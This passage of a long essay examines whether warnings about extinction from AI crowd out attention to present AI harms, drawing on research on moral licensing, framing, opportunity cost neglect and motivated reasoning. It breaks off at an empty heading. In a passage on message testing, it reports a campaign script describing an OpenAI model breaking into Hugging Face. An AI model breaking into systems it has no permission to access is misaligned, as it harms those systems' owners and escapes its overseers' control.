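| Kuper and Bott | All | 0.27 | −0.05 or 0.18 |
| Ferguson and colleagues | The later act is a bad deed | 0.25 | −0.04 by one method |
| Ferguson and colleagues | The later act is another good deed | 0.03 | – |
| Ferguson and colleagues | Foot-in-the-door | −0.44 | No clear sign of bias |
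| Rotella and colleagues | Others watch | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Rotella and colleagues | Nobody watches | 0.13 | −0.01 |

The row about another good deed is the most relevant to rival causes. When critics say that concern about extinction distracts people from biased software, they mean that worried people fail to do another good deed, not that they discriminate. Ferguson and colleagues found almost no licensing of that kind outside foot-in-the-door experiments.

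Neither the credits theory nor the credentials theory predicted the pattern well. Under the credits theory, for example, people should avoid a clearly bad act that contradicts their earlier good deed, because it would make them hypocrites. Ferguson and colleagues found licensing in exactly those experiments, although the effect disappeared when they reclassified which acts were clearly bad. Rating how bad an act seems across hundreds of experiments is difficult, so these results are only modest evidence against the theories.

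Attempts to replicate these experiments have mostly failed or found a much smaller effect. A project in many laboratories found Monin and Miller's effect among more than 3,000 people, but with a d of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. An earlier team had found that people became less generous after writing about their own good qualities, but *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports no such change, even in a sample of 940. Another team failed to replicate the finding about green products and cheating.

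*Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with the five applicants, using 932 Americans recruited online. Reviewers had approved the plan before the data were collected, which left little room for picking a flattering analysis. For ethnicity, the effect was between 0.02 and 0.08. For gender, it was between −0.50 and −0.38, so people who could pick the woman first were less inclined to favour a man afterwards. *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect* (Chambers, 2024) called the result "a resounding non-replication". Štěpán Bahník, one of the reviewers, suggested that participants twenty years ago may have felt they were choosing the applicant despite her sex, while people today may feel they are choosing her because of it.

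A single failed replication could be bad luck or a bad choice of experiment. In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues therefore retested 25 findings from randomly selected published studies, using samples two and a half times as large as the originals. About three quarters of the original findings had shown licensing. In the retests, two showed it, one of them only marginally. Five showed people following one good deed with another, and 18 showed no clear effect.

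Rotella and colleagues attribute these failures to experiments moving online, where nobody is watching. In their data, licensing averaged 0.30 in face-to-face experiments and 0.07 online. They may be right, but the figure for explicit observation comes from only 11 effects and 546 people, and the corrected estimate of 0.51 could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.79. Experiments in which someone watches may also differ from the others in unrecorded ways. Monin and Miller's results don't fit the explanation well either, because their students answered in writing and were promised confidentiality. Licensing probably happens in some face-to-face situations, but it is no longer safe to assume that a good deed usually makes people behave worse.

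### One action and then none

The single-action bias is a related idea that doesn't depend on morality. People facing a threat tend to take one protective step and stop, even if other steps are available and the one they took wasn't the best. Weber (2020), who named the bias, recounts in *Seeing Is Believing* that she noticed it early in her career, on a team studying farmers in Illinois. Farmers worried about global warming could change how they grew their crops, protect their prices through the futures market or lobby the government, but the ones she interviewed hardly ever did more than one of these.

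Weber's explanation is that fear signals that something needs doing. Fear is unpleasant, so people want to get rid of it, and it fades after the first action whether or not the danger has passed. She argues that pride in being part of a solution keeps people acting for longer.

The farmers may also have had sound reasons to stop. A farmer with irrigation has less to lose from a drought, so further protection is worth less to him, and each measure costs money. Researchers can learn from interviews that people took one step, but not whether a second would have been worth the cost. To distinguish the bias from a sensible decision to stop, they would have to show that people stop even when another step is clearly worth the money, or that people's fear fell by more than their risk did.

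Licensing and the single-action bias also apply to different deeds. Someone who moves her savings out of technology shares because she fears an AI disaster may feel less afraid afterwards, but she gains no moral licence because she has done nothing virtuous. Someone who gives to a charity for AI victims without being afraid may feel virtuous, but has no fear for the donation to reduce.

### When one climate measure weakens support for another

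Climate researchers have tested whether people who save energy at home see less need for government action. In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), the political scientist Seth Werfel reported survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan. He asked a randomly chosen group to list what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. This group was then less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the difference was larger among people who had done more.

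This resembles licensing, but Werfel's explanation was that the question made people think there had been enough progress. Someone who believes that households are already dealing with the problem adequately has a reason, perhaps a bad one, to oppose a tax, and that reason doesn't depend on feeling virtuous.

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found a similar effect in people who had not first done a good deed. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019) reports six experiments on a policy that would enrol households in green electricity unless they opted out. Fewer people supported a carbon tax when they could also choose this policy. The researchers thought the policy gave people false hope of a painless solution. Telling people how little the policy would achieve, and making the tax seem less costly, removed the effect without reducing support for the policy.

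Just thinking about small steps may have the same effect. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) describes a survey experiment in the farming sector. People who first thought about low-cost ways to cut emissions became less supportive of national climate policy.

By contrast, Gao (2019) found that people's attitudes to climate change became more favourable after they adopted low-carbon technology. In a 2019 meta-analysis of experiments on such spillovers, Alexander Maki and colleagues found that encouraging one green behaviour slightly increased people's intentions to do others. The effects on actual behaviour and support for policies were both slightly negative and close to zero.

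Part of the difference may come from how people think about what they have done. *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (Mullen and Monin, 2016) concludes that people tend to keep doing good when they connect a deed with their values, and to ease off when they think concretely about what they have accomplished. Someone who insulates a loft because she cares about the climate may be more likely to go on to support a tax than someone who sees the loft as a job to tick off a list. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) therefore recommends presenting household measures as steps towards the larger goal of limiting climate change.

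These experiments all concern two measures against the same problem, which limits what they imply about rival problems. A person who thinks household savings have dealt with carbon emissions has no reason to think they have dealt with malaria. But AI dangers might be similar enough to each other for people to make the same mistake. If a government requires safety tests for the most powerful models and ministers call this "AI regulation", voters may assume that somebody has taken care of biased hiring software too. Support for a separate law would then fall without anyone feeling licensed. Hagmann and colleagues' results suggest that telling people what the safety tests do not cover would be a fairly simple remedy.

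### The Ice Bucket Challenge

In the summer of 2014, millions of people filmed themselves tipping iced water over their heads, donated to fight the nerve disease ALS and dared their friends to do the same. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, criticised the campaign in the online magazine Quartz that August. He argued that people are willing to give only a limited amount, so a donation to one charity tends to reduce what they give to others, an effect he called "funding cannibalism".

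MacAskill supported the argument with research from his own organisation, which had found that half of every dollar it raised would have gone to charity anyway. The Ice Bucket Challenge had raised about $3 million by then, and he was willing to bet that other charities had lost much more than half of that. He also cited moral licensing, suggesting that people who had taken part in the challenge might feel entitled to ignore the next good cause. His evidence was Mazar and Zhong's experiment on green products and cheating, which another team later failed to replicate.

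The argument was reasonable given the evidence available in 2014. Economists have since tested the idea that giving is limited by studying disasters, because their timing doesn't depend on other charities' fundraising plans. In *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* (2021), Tatyana Deryugina and Benjamin Marx used American tax data to study giving after deadly tornadoes. In areas more than 20 miles from a tornado's path, households gave over $1 million more for each person killed. Charities based in those areas did not lose donations, and the data were precise enough to rule out a loss of more than 16 cents for each extra dollar given.

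MacAskill's bet implies that other charities lost well over 50 cents for every dollar the Ice Bucket Challenge raised. If the challenge affected giving to other charities the way a tornado does, they lost at most about $480,000 from the first $3 million it raised, and perhaps nothing.

Kimberley Scharf, Sarah Smith and Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm reached a similar conclusion in *Lift and Shift* (2022), a study of British donors during major disaster appeals. The appeals raised total giving. Some donors shifted the timing of their gifts to other charities, but those charities did not receive less over the following months. Anyone who looks only at the weeks around an appeal could therefore mistake postponed donations for lost ones.

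The ice bucket challenge may have affected other giving differently from a tornado. A tornado creates a new need, and donors may treat it as an exceptional expense, whereas ALS was as serious in 2013 as in 2014. The challenge was also public and fun, so its participants may have felt more virtuous than people do after a quiet donation. By the logic of Rotella and colleagues, a filmed good deed should earn more licence than a private one. Disaster donations therefore can't show that MacAskill was wrong about this campaign. But they show that a surge of giving to one cause need not reduce giving to others, and he had offered little evidence that this surge was different.

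### From signing a letter to ignoring a petition

No published experiment seems to have tested whether voicing concern about one danger of AI licenses people to neglect another. For licensing to support the distraction claim, people would have to treat voicing concern about extinction as a good deed that excuses them from dealing with present AI harms, and neglect those harms as a result often enough to matter.

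Expressing an opinion can sometimes have the same licensing effect as doing a good deed. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment from just before the 2008 election, in which supporters of Barack Obama who had a chance to endorse him became more willing to say that a police job suited a white candidate. But two later experiments with 4,371 Democrats found no such effect from endorsing a woman for president. Fear of extinction is also partly fear for oneself, and few people feel that protecting themselves, by checking a smoke alarm for example, entitles them to skip a charity collection.

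Most people who come across the risk of extinction have only read an article or watched a video about it. They haven't voiced any concern, and hearing a warning is not a good deed. The 39 men in Monin and Miller's study who read the sexist statements without rejecting them showed no licensing, and the people in Mazar and Zhong's experiment who only looked at green products did not cheat more. However, a review co-written by Effron concludes that seeing members of one's own group do good can be enough for licensing. A reader who admires the scientists who signed a letter might therefore take some moral credit for their action, but a bare report that AI is dangerous describes no good deed that could have this effect.

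People who do sign something are probably unusually committed, which makes licensing less likely. In a follow-up to the Obama experiment, participants divided money between an organisation serving a white community and one serving a Black community. Endorsing Obama led the more prejudiced participants to give more to the organisation serving the white community, while the less prejudiced tended, if anything, to give more to the one serving the Black community. Someone who cares enough about AI to sign a letter may similarly be more willing to sign the next.

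Even if signing a letter about extinction from AI gives someone a moral licence, she may not use it to neglect facial recognition. She could take a taxi instead of a bus, or buy the designer jeans that people in one experiment preferred after imagining that they had volunteered. The more freely people can use a licence, the less it is likely to reduce their concern about facial recognition. Moral credentials would keep the effect within AI, but only for people who see extinction and facial recognition as parts of one subject. Similarly, the single-action bias could make signatories less worried about facial recognition if they feel a single fear of "AI", but not if the two problems worry them separately.

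The effect also has to be large enough to notice. Suppose 1,000 people see a petition about facial recognition, and 20% of them would normally sign it. If 50 of the 1,000 have already signed a letter about extinction, ten of those 50 would normally sign the petition too. The effects below assume that people's willingness to sign follows a bell curve.

| Effect of signing the letter | Signatures from the 50 | Total signatures |
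|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 200 |
| Licensing of 0.15, as in the large replication | 8 | 198 |
| Licensing of 0.51, as when others watch | 4 | 194 |
| The foot-in-the-door effect of 0.44 | 17 | 207 |

With these numbers, even strong licensing reduces the petition's signatures by only 3%, because most people never signed the letter. If signing one thing makes people readier to sign another, the petition gains slightly more than 3%. The loss could matter more among a small group whose efforts are hard to replace, such as legislators or major donors. They also act in public, where the remaining evidence for licensing is strongest.

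Licensing may matter more in how people judge AI companies than in how they judge themselves. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read about an executive who had promoted white employees over Black ones. They condemned him less if they had learned of his earlier good deeds. The exception was when his motive was plainly racist and the good deeds had been for racial equality, which made him look like a hypocrite. By analogy, a company whose leaders warn about extinction might get the benefit of the doubt when its hiring software produces a questionable result. In related studies, members of the group affected by the behavior were less forgiving, so job applicants the software rejected would probably be less forgiving too.

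## Framing and forced comparison

Whether two problems look like rivals also depends on how people present them. An emphasis frame stresses some aspects of an issue and so changes which considerations people weigh. One newspaper might cover a new data centre mainly as a source of jobs, and another mainly as a drain on the electricity supply. Both reports could be accurate, but their readers would think about different things.

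Equivalent wordings give exactly the same facts. A surgeon can say that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die, and a patient who agrees after hearing the first version but would have refused after the second is being inconsistent. A reader who turns against the data centre after learning about its electricity use is consistent, because electricity use is a relevant consideration that the other newspaper played down.

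Poll questions can also act as emphasis frames. The Stanford Daily's *Either way you put it?* describes a poll in which Stanford researchers tried two questions. The first asked for the country's most important problem, and about 1% of people named global warming while 36% named the economy. The second asked which problem would be the world's most serious in future "if nothing is done to stop it", and the environment and global warming came top. Both questions asked for a single problem, so a limit on the number of answers can't explain the difference. The second question made people think about the future, the rest of the world and what would happen if nobody acted.

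### Judging a problem alone or beside another

Psychologists call judging something by itself separate evaluation, and judging it next to an alternative joint evaluation. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviewed experiments in which people's preferences reversed between the two. In one, students said what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the other had 10,000 entries and looked new. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, but when each student saw only one, the newer-looking one got higher offers.

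According to Hsee and colleagues' evaluability hypothesis, features that are hard to judge in isolation count for more once people have something to compare them with. For example, few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect.

The same reversal happens with unrelated social problems. Daniel Kahneman and Ilana Ritov showed people headlines about various problems and asked how much they would contribute to solving them. People who judged the problems separately offered more to save Australian mammals that hunters had nearly wiped out than to prevent skin cancer among farm workers, but those who judged them together offered more for the farm workers. Hsee and colleagues suggest that people compare a problem seen alone with others of its kind. Skin cancer may seem modest for a human disease, while the loss of several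 species seems grave for a wildlife problem. When people see the two together, they notice that only skin cancer threatens human health.

By the same reasoning, biased hiring software could seem very serious to someone comparing it with other software faults, but minor to someone who has just read about extinction. Extinction from AI could in turn seem speculative next to nuclear war, which would use weapons that already exist.

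An option can lose first place without losing much support. Hsee and colleagues describe two other experiments in which people said how much they would pay to hire a programmer and to buy a CD player.

| Option | Average offer when judged alone | Average offer when judged with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer with more experience | $26,800 | $33,200 |
| Programmer with better grades | $32,700 | $31,200 |
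| CD player with better sound | $212 | $228 |
| CD player that holds more discs | $256 | $204 |

When people evaluated the two programmers jointly rather than separately, they offered the one with better grades $1,500 less and the other $6,400 more. The one with better grades came second mainly because of the increase in the other's offers. The CD player that held more discs, however, lost value in joint evaluation, with offers falling by $52. The two cases would look the same in a poll that recorded only people's first choices.

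The reversal with CD players disappeared when people learned how much sound quality varied among the models on sale, because they could then judge one player's sound without a second for comparison. People who know a lot about several AI risks should therefore be less affected by seeing two of them together. Most newspaper readers are probably between separate and joint evaluation, since someone reading about extinction today may remember last week's article on facial recognition.

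Mentioning another goal can also reduce support for a policy. *Facing trade-offs* (2022) describes an experiment with 2,233 people in Germany. Those who read about the drawbacks of climate policies for particular groups supported the policies less and were less certain of their answers. But they had learned something new about what they were judging, unlike someone who sees AI listed next to nuclear war.

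### Costs that people usually overlook

People often seem to forget the opportunity cost of a choice, which is whatever they give up by making it. It may therefore be surprising that they think a new concern takes something from an old one.

In *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009) asked 150 students to imagine that they could buy a DVD for $14.99. Half chose between buying it and not buying it, and 75% of them chose to buy. For the other half, the second option was worded as keeping the $14.99 for other purchases, and only 55% chose to buy. The choice was the same in both versions, because anyone who doesn't buy the DVD keeps the money. Since the reminder made a difference, not all the students had already been thinking about what else they could buy.

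The effect also appeared with real money. Students who had just earned $10 had to buy either a $10 travel mug or a $3.99 ceramic one. When the description of the cheaper mug included the $6.01 they would have left over, the share choosing it rose from 40% to 60%.

Later experiments found a smaller effect. *Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2023) combined 39 experiments and estimated an effect size, d, of 0.22, or 0.16 without the original studies. At 0.16, if half of all people would normally buy something, a reminder of the opportunity cost would cut that to about 43%.

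People overlook opportunity costs in public policy too. In *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, Persson and Tinghög (2020) asked members of the Swedish public and international experts on health priorities to decide whether to fund a health programme. Participants were six to ten percentage points less likely to fund it after a reminder that the money could pay for other programmes.

This makes the competition intuition puzzling. People who forget that money spent on a DVD can't be spent on other things would presumably also forget that the same is true of time spent on an article about extinction. Yet critics of extinction warnings often immediately name the problem they think is losing attention.

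People may see concerns about AI and other problems as rivals because somebody else has already named one as the alternative to the other. Frederick and colleagues describe a member of their group who could not decide between a $1,000 stereo and a $700 one. A salesman asked whether the customer would prefer the expensive stereo or the cheaper one and $300 worth of CDs, and the customer immediately bought the cheaper one. The customer could easily subtract 700 from 1,000, but had not thought about what the difference would buy.

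The headline of *Nature*'s 2023 editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", resembles the salesman's question. It names a problem that concern about extinction might displace, so readers don't have to think of one themselves. It also implies that people should talk about only one of the two. The editorial ended with a similar contrast, which Price quotes, between "fearmongering narratives" and "serious discussion about actual risks". A headline like "AI poses risks today and may pose worse ones tomorrow" would mention both subjects without making them compete.

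Pollsters sometimes ask either-or questions too. In June 2008, when petrol prices were high, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether protecting the environment or developing new sources of energy should be the more important priority. Environmental Defense Fund's *The Problem with the Pew Poll* (2008) objected that a country can do both, and asked what people would have said if the choice had been between clean and dirty energy. The objection is fair, but if Pew used the same wording throughout, the wording can't explain why Americans' priorities had shifted towards energy in only four months.

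Either-or wording may lead people to see AI risks as rivals, but this is still only a hypothesis. The experiments on opportunity costs show that people consider an alternative more when somebody mentions it, but those experiments mostly involved money, which really was limited. To test the hypothesis, researchers could show some people the *Nature* headline and others a version that mentions both risks without opposing them, then ask both groups whether attention to one risk takes attention from the other. Experiments with headlines about AI catastrophe have measured concern about present harms, not the belief that the two compete.

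Two other explanations don't depend on wording. Spiller (2011) found in *Opportunity Cost Consideration* that people think more about opportunity costs when they feel their resources are limited. Researchers who live from one grant to the next probably often feel this way. Some evidence suggests that people under such constraints also exaggerate what they are giving up.

People may also have an alternative in mind already. In another of Frederick and colleagues' experiments, students chose between two mobile phones whose prices differed by $20. Some had first listed things they would like to buy for about $20, supposedly for a separate study. Of these students, 47% chose the cheaper phone, compared with 30% of those who had made no list. Someone who has spent the morning reading about wildfires may likewise think of climate change unprompted when they see a warning about AI.

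The three explanations are compatible, but they apply to different people. An either-or headline could affect anyone who reads it, while tight budgets and existing concerns would mainly affect people who already work on another problem or care a lot about it.

### "Alongside" pandemics and nuclear war

The May 2023 statement on extinction, written by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), also put AI next to other problems. Its single sentence called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Unlike the *Nature* headline, it did not present a choice between them. But people can read "alongside" to mean that AI is exactly as important as nuclear war, that the two are roughly in the same class, or just that AI belongs somewhere on the list.

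In a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The organisation's *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up with 1,101 other American adults recruited online. The researchers asked them to explain their answers, then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed by theme. A comment could fit more than one theme.

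| Theme | Share of the 342 who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of those who mentioned other priorities were responding directly to the comparison. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Rethink Priorities cautions that the wording may have prompted many of these comments. People who thought the comparison was exaggerated might still have wanted action on AI and agreed with a statement that left out pandemics and nuclear war.

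The wording cannot explain everything, though, because many people brought up problems the statement did not mention, especially climate change. One predicted that environmental change would make humans extinct "way way sooner" than AI could. These people thought of an alternative themselves, but they had just read a list of global threats, which makes it easy to think of another.

Younger people were more likely than older people to mention other priorities (43.3% compared with 27.8%). The median age was 30, so many of the older group were in their thirties. Rethink Priorities suggests the gap reflects young people's concern about climate change and other progressive causes. But the researchers found it while exploring the data rather than testing a prediction, and they recommend checking it in a larger sample.

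They also warn that the reasons people give may be rationalisations. Someone might dislike the statement because it sounds alarmist, but write about climate change because that seems a more respectable objection. People may also have several reasons, so that answering the one they gave would not change their minds.

The results make the puzzle about opportunity costs look smaller. The 36% who mentioned other priorities were about 123 people, or 11% of everyone in the survey. The researchers did not sort the comments of people who agreed, some of whom may also have had other priorities in mind. But most people who disagreed did not mention a more important problem, even though the statement had just named two. Similarly, in one of Frederick and colleagues' experiments, only 13% of students choosing between two stereos mentioned other things they could buy, or 30% when the options included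 a reminder of the money left over. Perhaps most people overlook what a new concern might displace, and those who notice are more likely to say so in public.

### Ranking problems without seeing rivals

The people who mentioned other priorities ranked AI below another problem, but they didn't necessarily think AI was taking anything away from it. Of the 21 comments that Rethink Priorities printed as examples of this theme, only one mentioned moving resources, saying that "AI resources should be diverted to climate change and social movements". Even this person did not claim that AI had taken those resources from climate change. Most of the others said that another threat was worse or more urgent.

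Judging whether two goals are compatible is different from choosing between them, as research on the economy and the environment shows. Drews, Antal and van den Bergh (2018), in *Challenges in Assessing Public Opinion on Economic Growth Versus Environment*, examined many large surveys from Europe and the United States. More people saw economic growth and environmental protection as compatible than did not. Yet people readily ranked the two when pollsters made them choose, and in most surveys and countries they put the environment first.

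A forced choice may also reveal little about how people view one of the two options. Kenny's *Are Environment Versus Economy Trade-Off Questions More About Environmental or Economic Attitudes?* analysed a 2016 British survey that asked people to place themselves between prioritising economic growth and prioritising the environment. Their answers were fairly closely related to their other views on environmental protection, but hardly at all to their financial worries or views on redistribution. By analogy, a person who ranks nuclear war above AI may mainly be expressing doubts about AI. Some comments in Rethink Priorities' study fit this, since 7.9% of the people who disagreed said both that other problems mattered more and that AI was not yet a threat.

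Asking people directly is a better way to measure whether they see two goals as rivals. *Mutually Reinforcing or Excluding* (Wonneberger, Azrout and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,863 Dutch adults to rate four statements about growth and the environment, such as "Economic growth always harms the environment". On a scale where 7 meant fully compatible, the average was 3.7, slightly below the midpoint.

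People who felt more threatened by climate change saw the two goals as less compatible, as did those who paid more attention to environmental news. People who were optimistic about the economy or followed economic news saw them as more compatible. All of these links were weak, and the survey can't show what caused them. A similar scale for AI could include statements such as "The public can take both extinction and biased software seriously" and "Time spent discussing extinction is time lost for present harms". Unlike a ranking, it would measure whether people think the concerns compete.

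### Messages about jobs, children and extinction

Campaigners who want stricter rules for AI have begun testing which dangers to talk about. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers came from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They want to mobilise the public to demand regulation that would reduce every kind of AI risk, including extinction.

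The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and people picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth out of six, but for most other groups it was last or second to last.

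This method, maximum difference scaling, is also a forced comparison and has the same drawback as polls that allow only one answer. The results show that extinction persuades people less than jobs do, but it may still persuade them. The results don't show that hearing about extinction makes people less willing to act on jobs. People were also predicting what would move them to act, and their predictions may be wrong.

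Trippenbach and colleagues think messages about extinction do badly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI. The wording of individual messages can matter too. Messages about mental health scored poorly largely because of one about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality.

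Some of their other findings suggest that concerns can support one another. In an earlier survey in five countries, they identified a group they call "World Guardians", who worry more than average about climate change and were the most likely to say that there is too little regulation of AI. The researchers identified the group partly by its concern about AI, so it doesn't represent everyone who worries about the climate, but its members had both concerns. Google searches for "AI extinction" also rose in August 2025, when news about a teenager's suicide led to a much larger rise in searches about AI and suicide. Reports of a present harm may have made a few people curious about extinction too.

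Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a different approach, presenting the dangers as parts of one story. Engagious, an American research firm, ran focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. The most successful script began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children. It then described how an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, moved on to possible catastrophes and ended with proposals for regulation. It worked with both sexes and both political camps.

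The first version relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. When the firm replaced the warnings with the Hugging Face story, participants found catastrophe much more plausible. Even in the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so campaigners for such policies may not need people to agree on which danger matters most.

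Focus groups can show how people talk about a subject and why a message fails. They cannot show how common a view is among the public, because they involve few people, who may also influence one another. Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor the name of a client in its summary. The firm also changed several parts of the script between rounds. In the second round, for example, the script acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the Hugging Face story may not be the only reason for the better response.

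Engagious does not report trying the dangers in a different order, either. People who heard about Hugging Face first, without any mention of jobs, might have been just as alarmed. The two projects also used different messages and measured different reactions, so their results don't establish that extinction does badly when people have to choose between it and jobs, and better when it follows jobs in the same story. Neither project reported whether people became less worried about jobs after hearing about extinction.

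## Motives for calling another concern a distraction

People may also call a concern a distraction because it suits them to think so. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. People can rarely believe whatever they like, but they tend to apply stricter tests to conclusions they dislike than to ones they welcome.

Suppose two surveys, each of 200 people, reach opposite conclusions about whether news about the risk of extinction from AI makes readers forget about biased software. A campaigner against biased software reads the summary of the survey that supports her view and accepts it. She then searches the other survey for faults and finds a real one, its small sample. She never checks the sample size of the survey she accepted, which is just as small.

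### Zero-sum when it suits

In *The politics of zero-sum thinking*, Davidai and Ongis (2019) argued that people use zero-sum beliefs in this selective way. In six studies with 3,223 people in total, they found that liberals and conservatives both see life as zero-sum, but on different subjects. Liberals were more likely to think that the rich gain at other people's expense, and conservatives were more likely to think this of women, minorities and immigrants. They suggested that conservatives stress what people would lose if existing arrangements changed because they want to defend those arrangements, while liberals stress what people are already losing because they want change.

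Wealth and discrimination might work differently, so one of the experiments covered only race in the United States. Davidai and Ongis recruited 296 Americans online and randomly split them into two groups. One group rated statements in which black people gained at white people's expense, for example that the easier it is for black students to get into college, the harder it becomes for white students. The other group rated statements in which white people gained and black people lost. Both versions of the college example are true if colleges have a fixed number of places, and neither has to be true if colleges can easily add more, so there is little reason to accept one version and reject the other.

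People's answers depended on their politics and on who gained. Positive numbers in the table mean that conservatives agreed more than liberals, and negative numbers mean the reverse. The last two rows come from a similar 197-person experiment on wages and profits.

| Who gains | Who loses | Correlation between conservatism and agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | White people | 0.35 |
| White people | Black people | −0.33 |
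| Employees | Employers | 0.44 |
| Employers | Employees | −0.17 |

The last correlation is too weak to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the other three are clear.

Liberals might have rejected the first kind of statement only because they think black Americans have made little progress. Davidai and Ongis tested this with statements about political influence. When a statement mentioned only that black people's influence had grown since the early 1960s, agreement was unrelated to politics. When it added that this growth came at white people's expense, conservatives agreed more than liberals.

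The pattern describes averages, and many people did not fit it. About 73% of liberals saw things as zero-sum in the way that suited their politics, but only 57% of conservatives did. Each person also rated only one version of the statements, so the experiment could not show that any individual held contradictory views. Davidai and Ongis also could not tell sincere belief from rhetoric, since a person may say that one group's gain is another's loss to win an argument.

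Roberts and Davidai had asked people about gains by their own side and its rivals, but the statements about college and wages did not require people to belong to either group. A liberal does not have to be black to think that black students are losing out. Sympathy with one side may therefore be enough to make people see an issue as zero-sum. A newspaper reader with no stake in AI research might see attention as zero-sum because she sides with the job applicants whom biased software rejects. But Americans have had decades to form loyalties about race and wages, and few people outside the field have such strong loyalties about AI.

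### Disliking the remedy

People may also deny a problem because they dislike what others want to do about it. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports four studies of this effect. In one experiment, described in Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, then evaluated a policy for dealing with the warming. Among Republicans, 22% believed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy relied on a carbon tax or other regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market, for example through new green technology. The policy made no difference to what Democrats believed.

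Liberals did something similar about crime. Those who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often violent home break-ins happen when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws than when it was tighter ones.

The Republicans' reaction may have reflected more than wishful thinking, because a reader who distrusts the people who usually propose carbon taxes might reasonably be warier of a forecast that comes with such a proposal. The experiments were also small, with 120 to 188 participants each, so each of the two percentages probably comes from a few dozen Republicans.

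More recent work suggests that a difference of 33 percentage points is unusually large. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, including Campbell and Kay, tested ten well-known messages about climate change on 13,544 Americans in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026). Six changed people's attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects varied little between the parties.

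In *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) studied whether remedies also affect how much attention people think a problem deserves. In four experiments, they took issues on which liberals and conservatives did not differ and paired them with remedies that one side favours. The two sides then began to disagree about how important the issues were. People played down an issue's importance when they disliked the remedy and exaggerated it when they liked the remedy. One experiment suggested that this happens partly because people believe one party's gain is the other's loss.

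Many people associate catastrophic AI risk with particular remedies, such as the six-month pause that the March 2023 open letter demanded or limits on releasing models openly. A programmer whose business depends on such models has a reason to hope that the risk is small. Calling the risk a distraction lets him reject the remedy while sounding concerned about AI. Similarly, someone who dislikes anti-discrimination law has a reason to consider biased software a trivial problem. This motive may be weaker among ordinary voters, who have less to lose.

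### Competing for recognition

Members of groups in violent conflicts often try to establish that their side has suffered more than the other. Noor, Shnabel and colleagues, in *When suffering begets suffering* (2012), call this competitive victimhood. They trace it to groups' general tendency to compete and to the deep sense of victimhood that conflicts create, and argue that it makes conflicts worse and harder to end.

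One earlier study linked this behaviour to a wish to protect the group's moral identity. Halabi, Noor and Dovidio, in *Replicating What Motivates Conflicting Groups to Engage in Competitive Victimhood*, examined both that motive and a need for power. In a dispute between campaigners, someone who wants moral recognition might be satisfied if the other camp acknowledged the harm she works on, but someone who wants power would still want the other camp's seats on advisory boards.

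Both AI camps say that others have mistreated them. Bristow and colleagues report that some researchers on algorithmic harms suffered professionally for raising the subject, often at companies that now invest heavily in work on catastrophic risk. They also report that researchers on catastrophic risk object to being punished socially and professionally for raising their concerns in good faith. People with such grievances may take sympathy for the other camp as a slight.

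The comparison with violent conflict is imperfect. In a war, each side has usually hurt the other, so admitting the enemy's suffering can feel like admitting guilt. People who fear extinction mostly didn't build the software that rejects job applicants, so they have less reason to feel guilty about the harm it does. Human extinction also has no victims yet, so nobody can claim to have suffered more from it. The theory therefore applies better to researchers seeking recognition for their work than to the harms themselves.

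### Changing the subject

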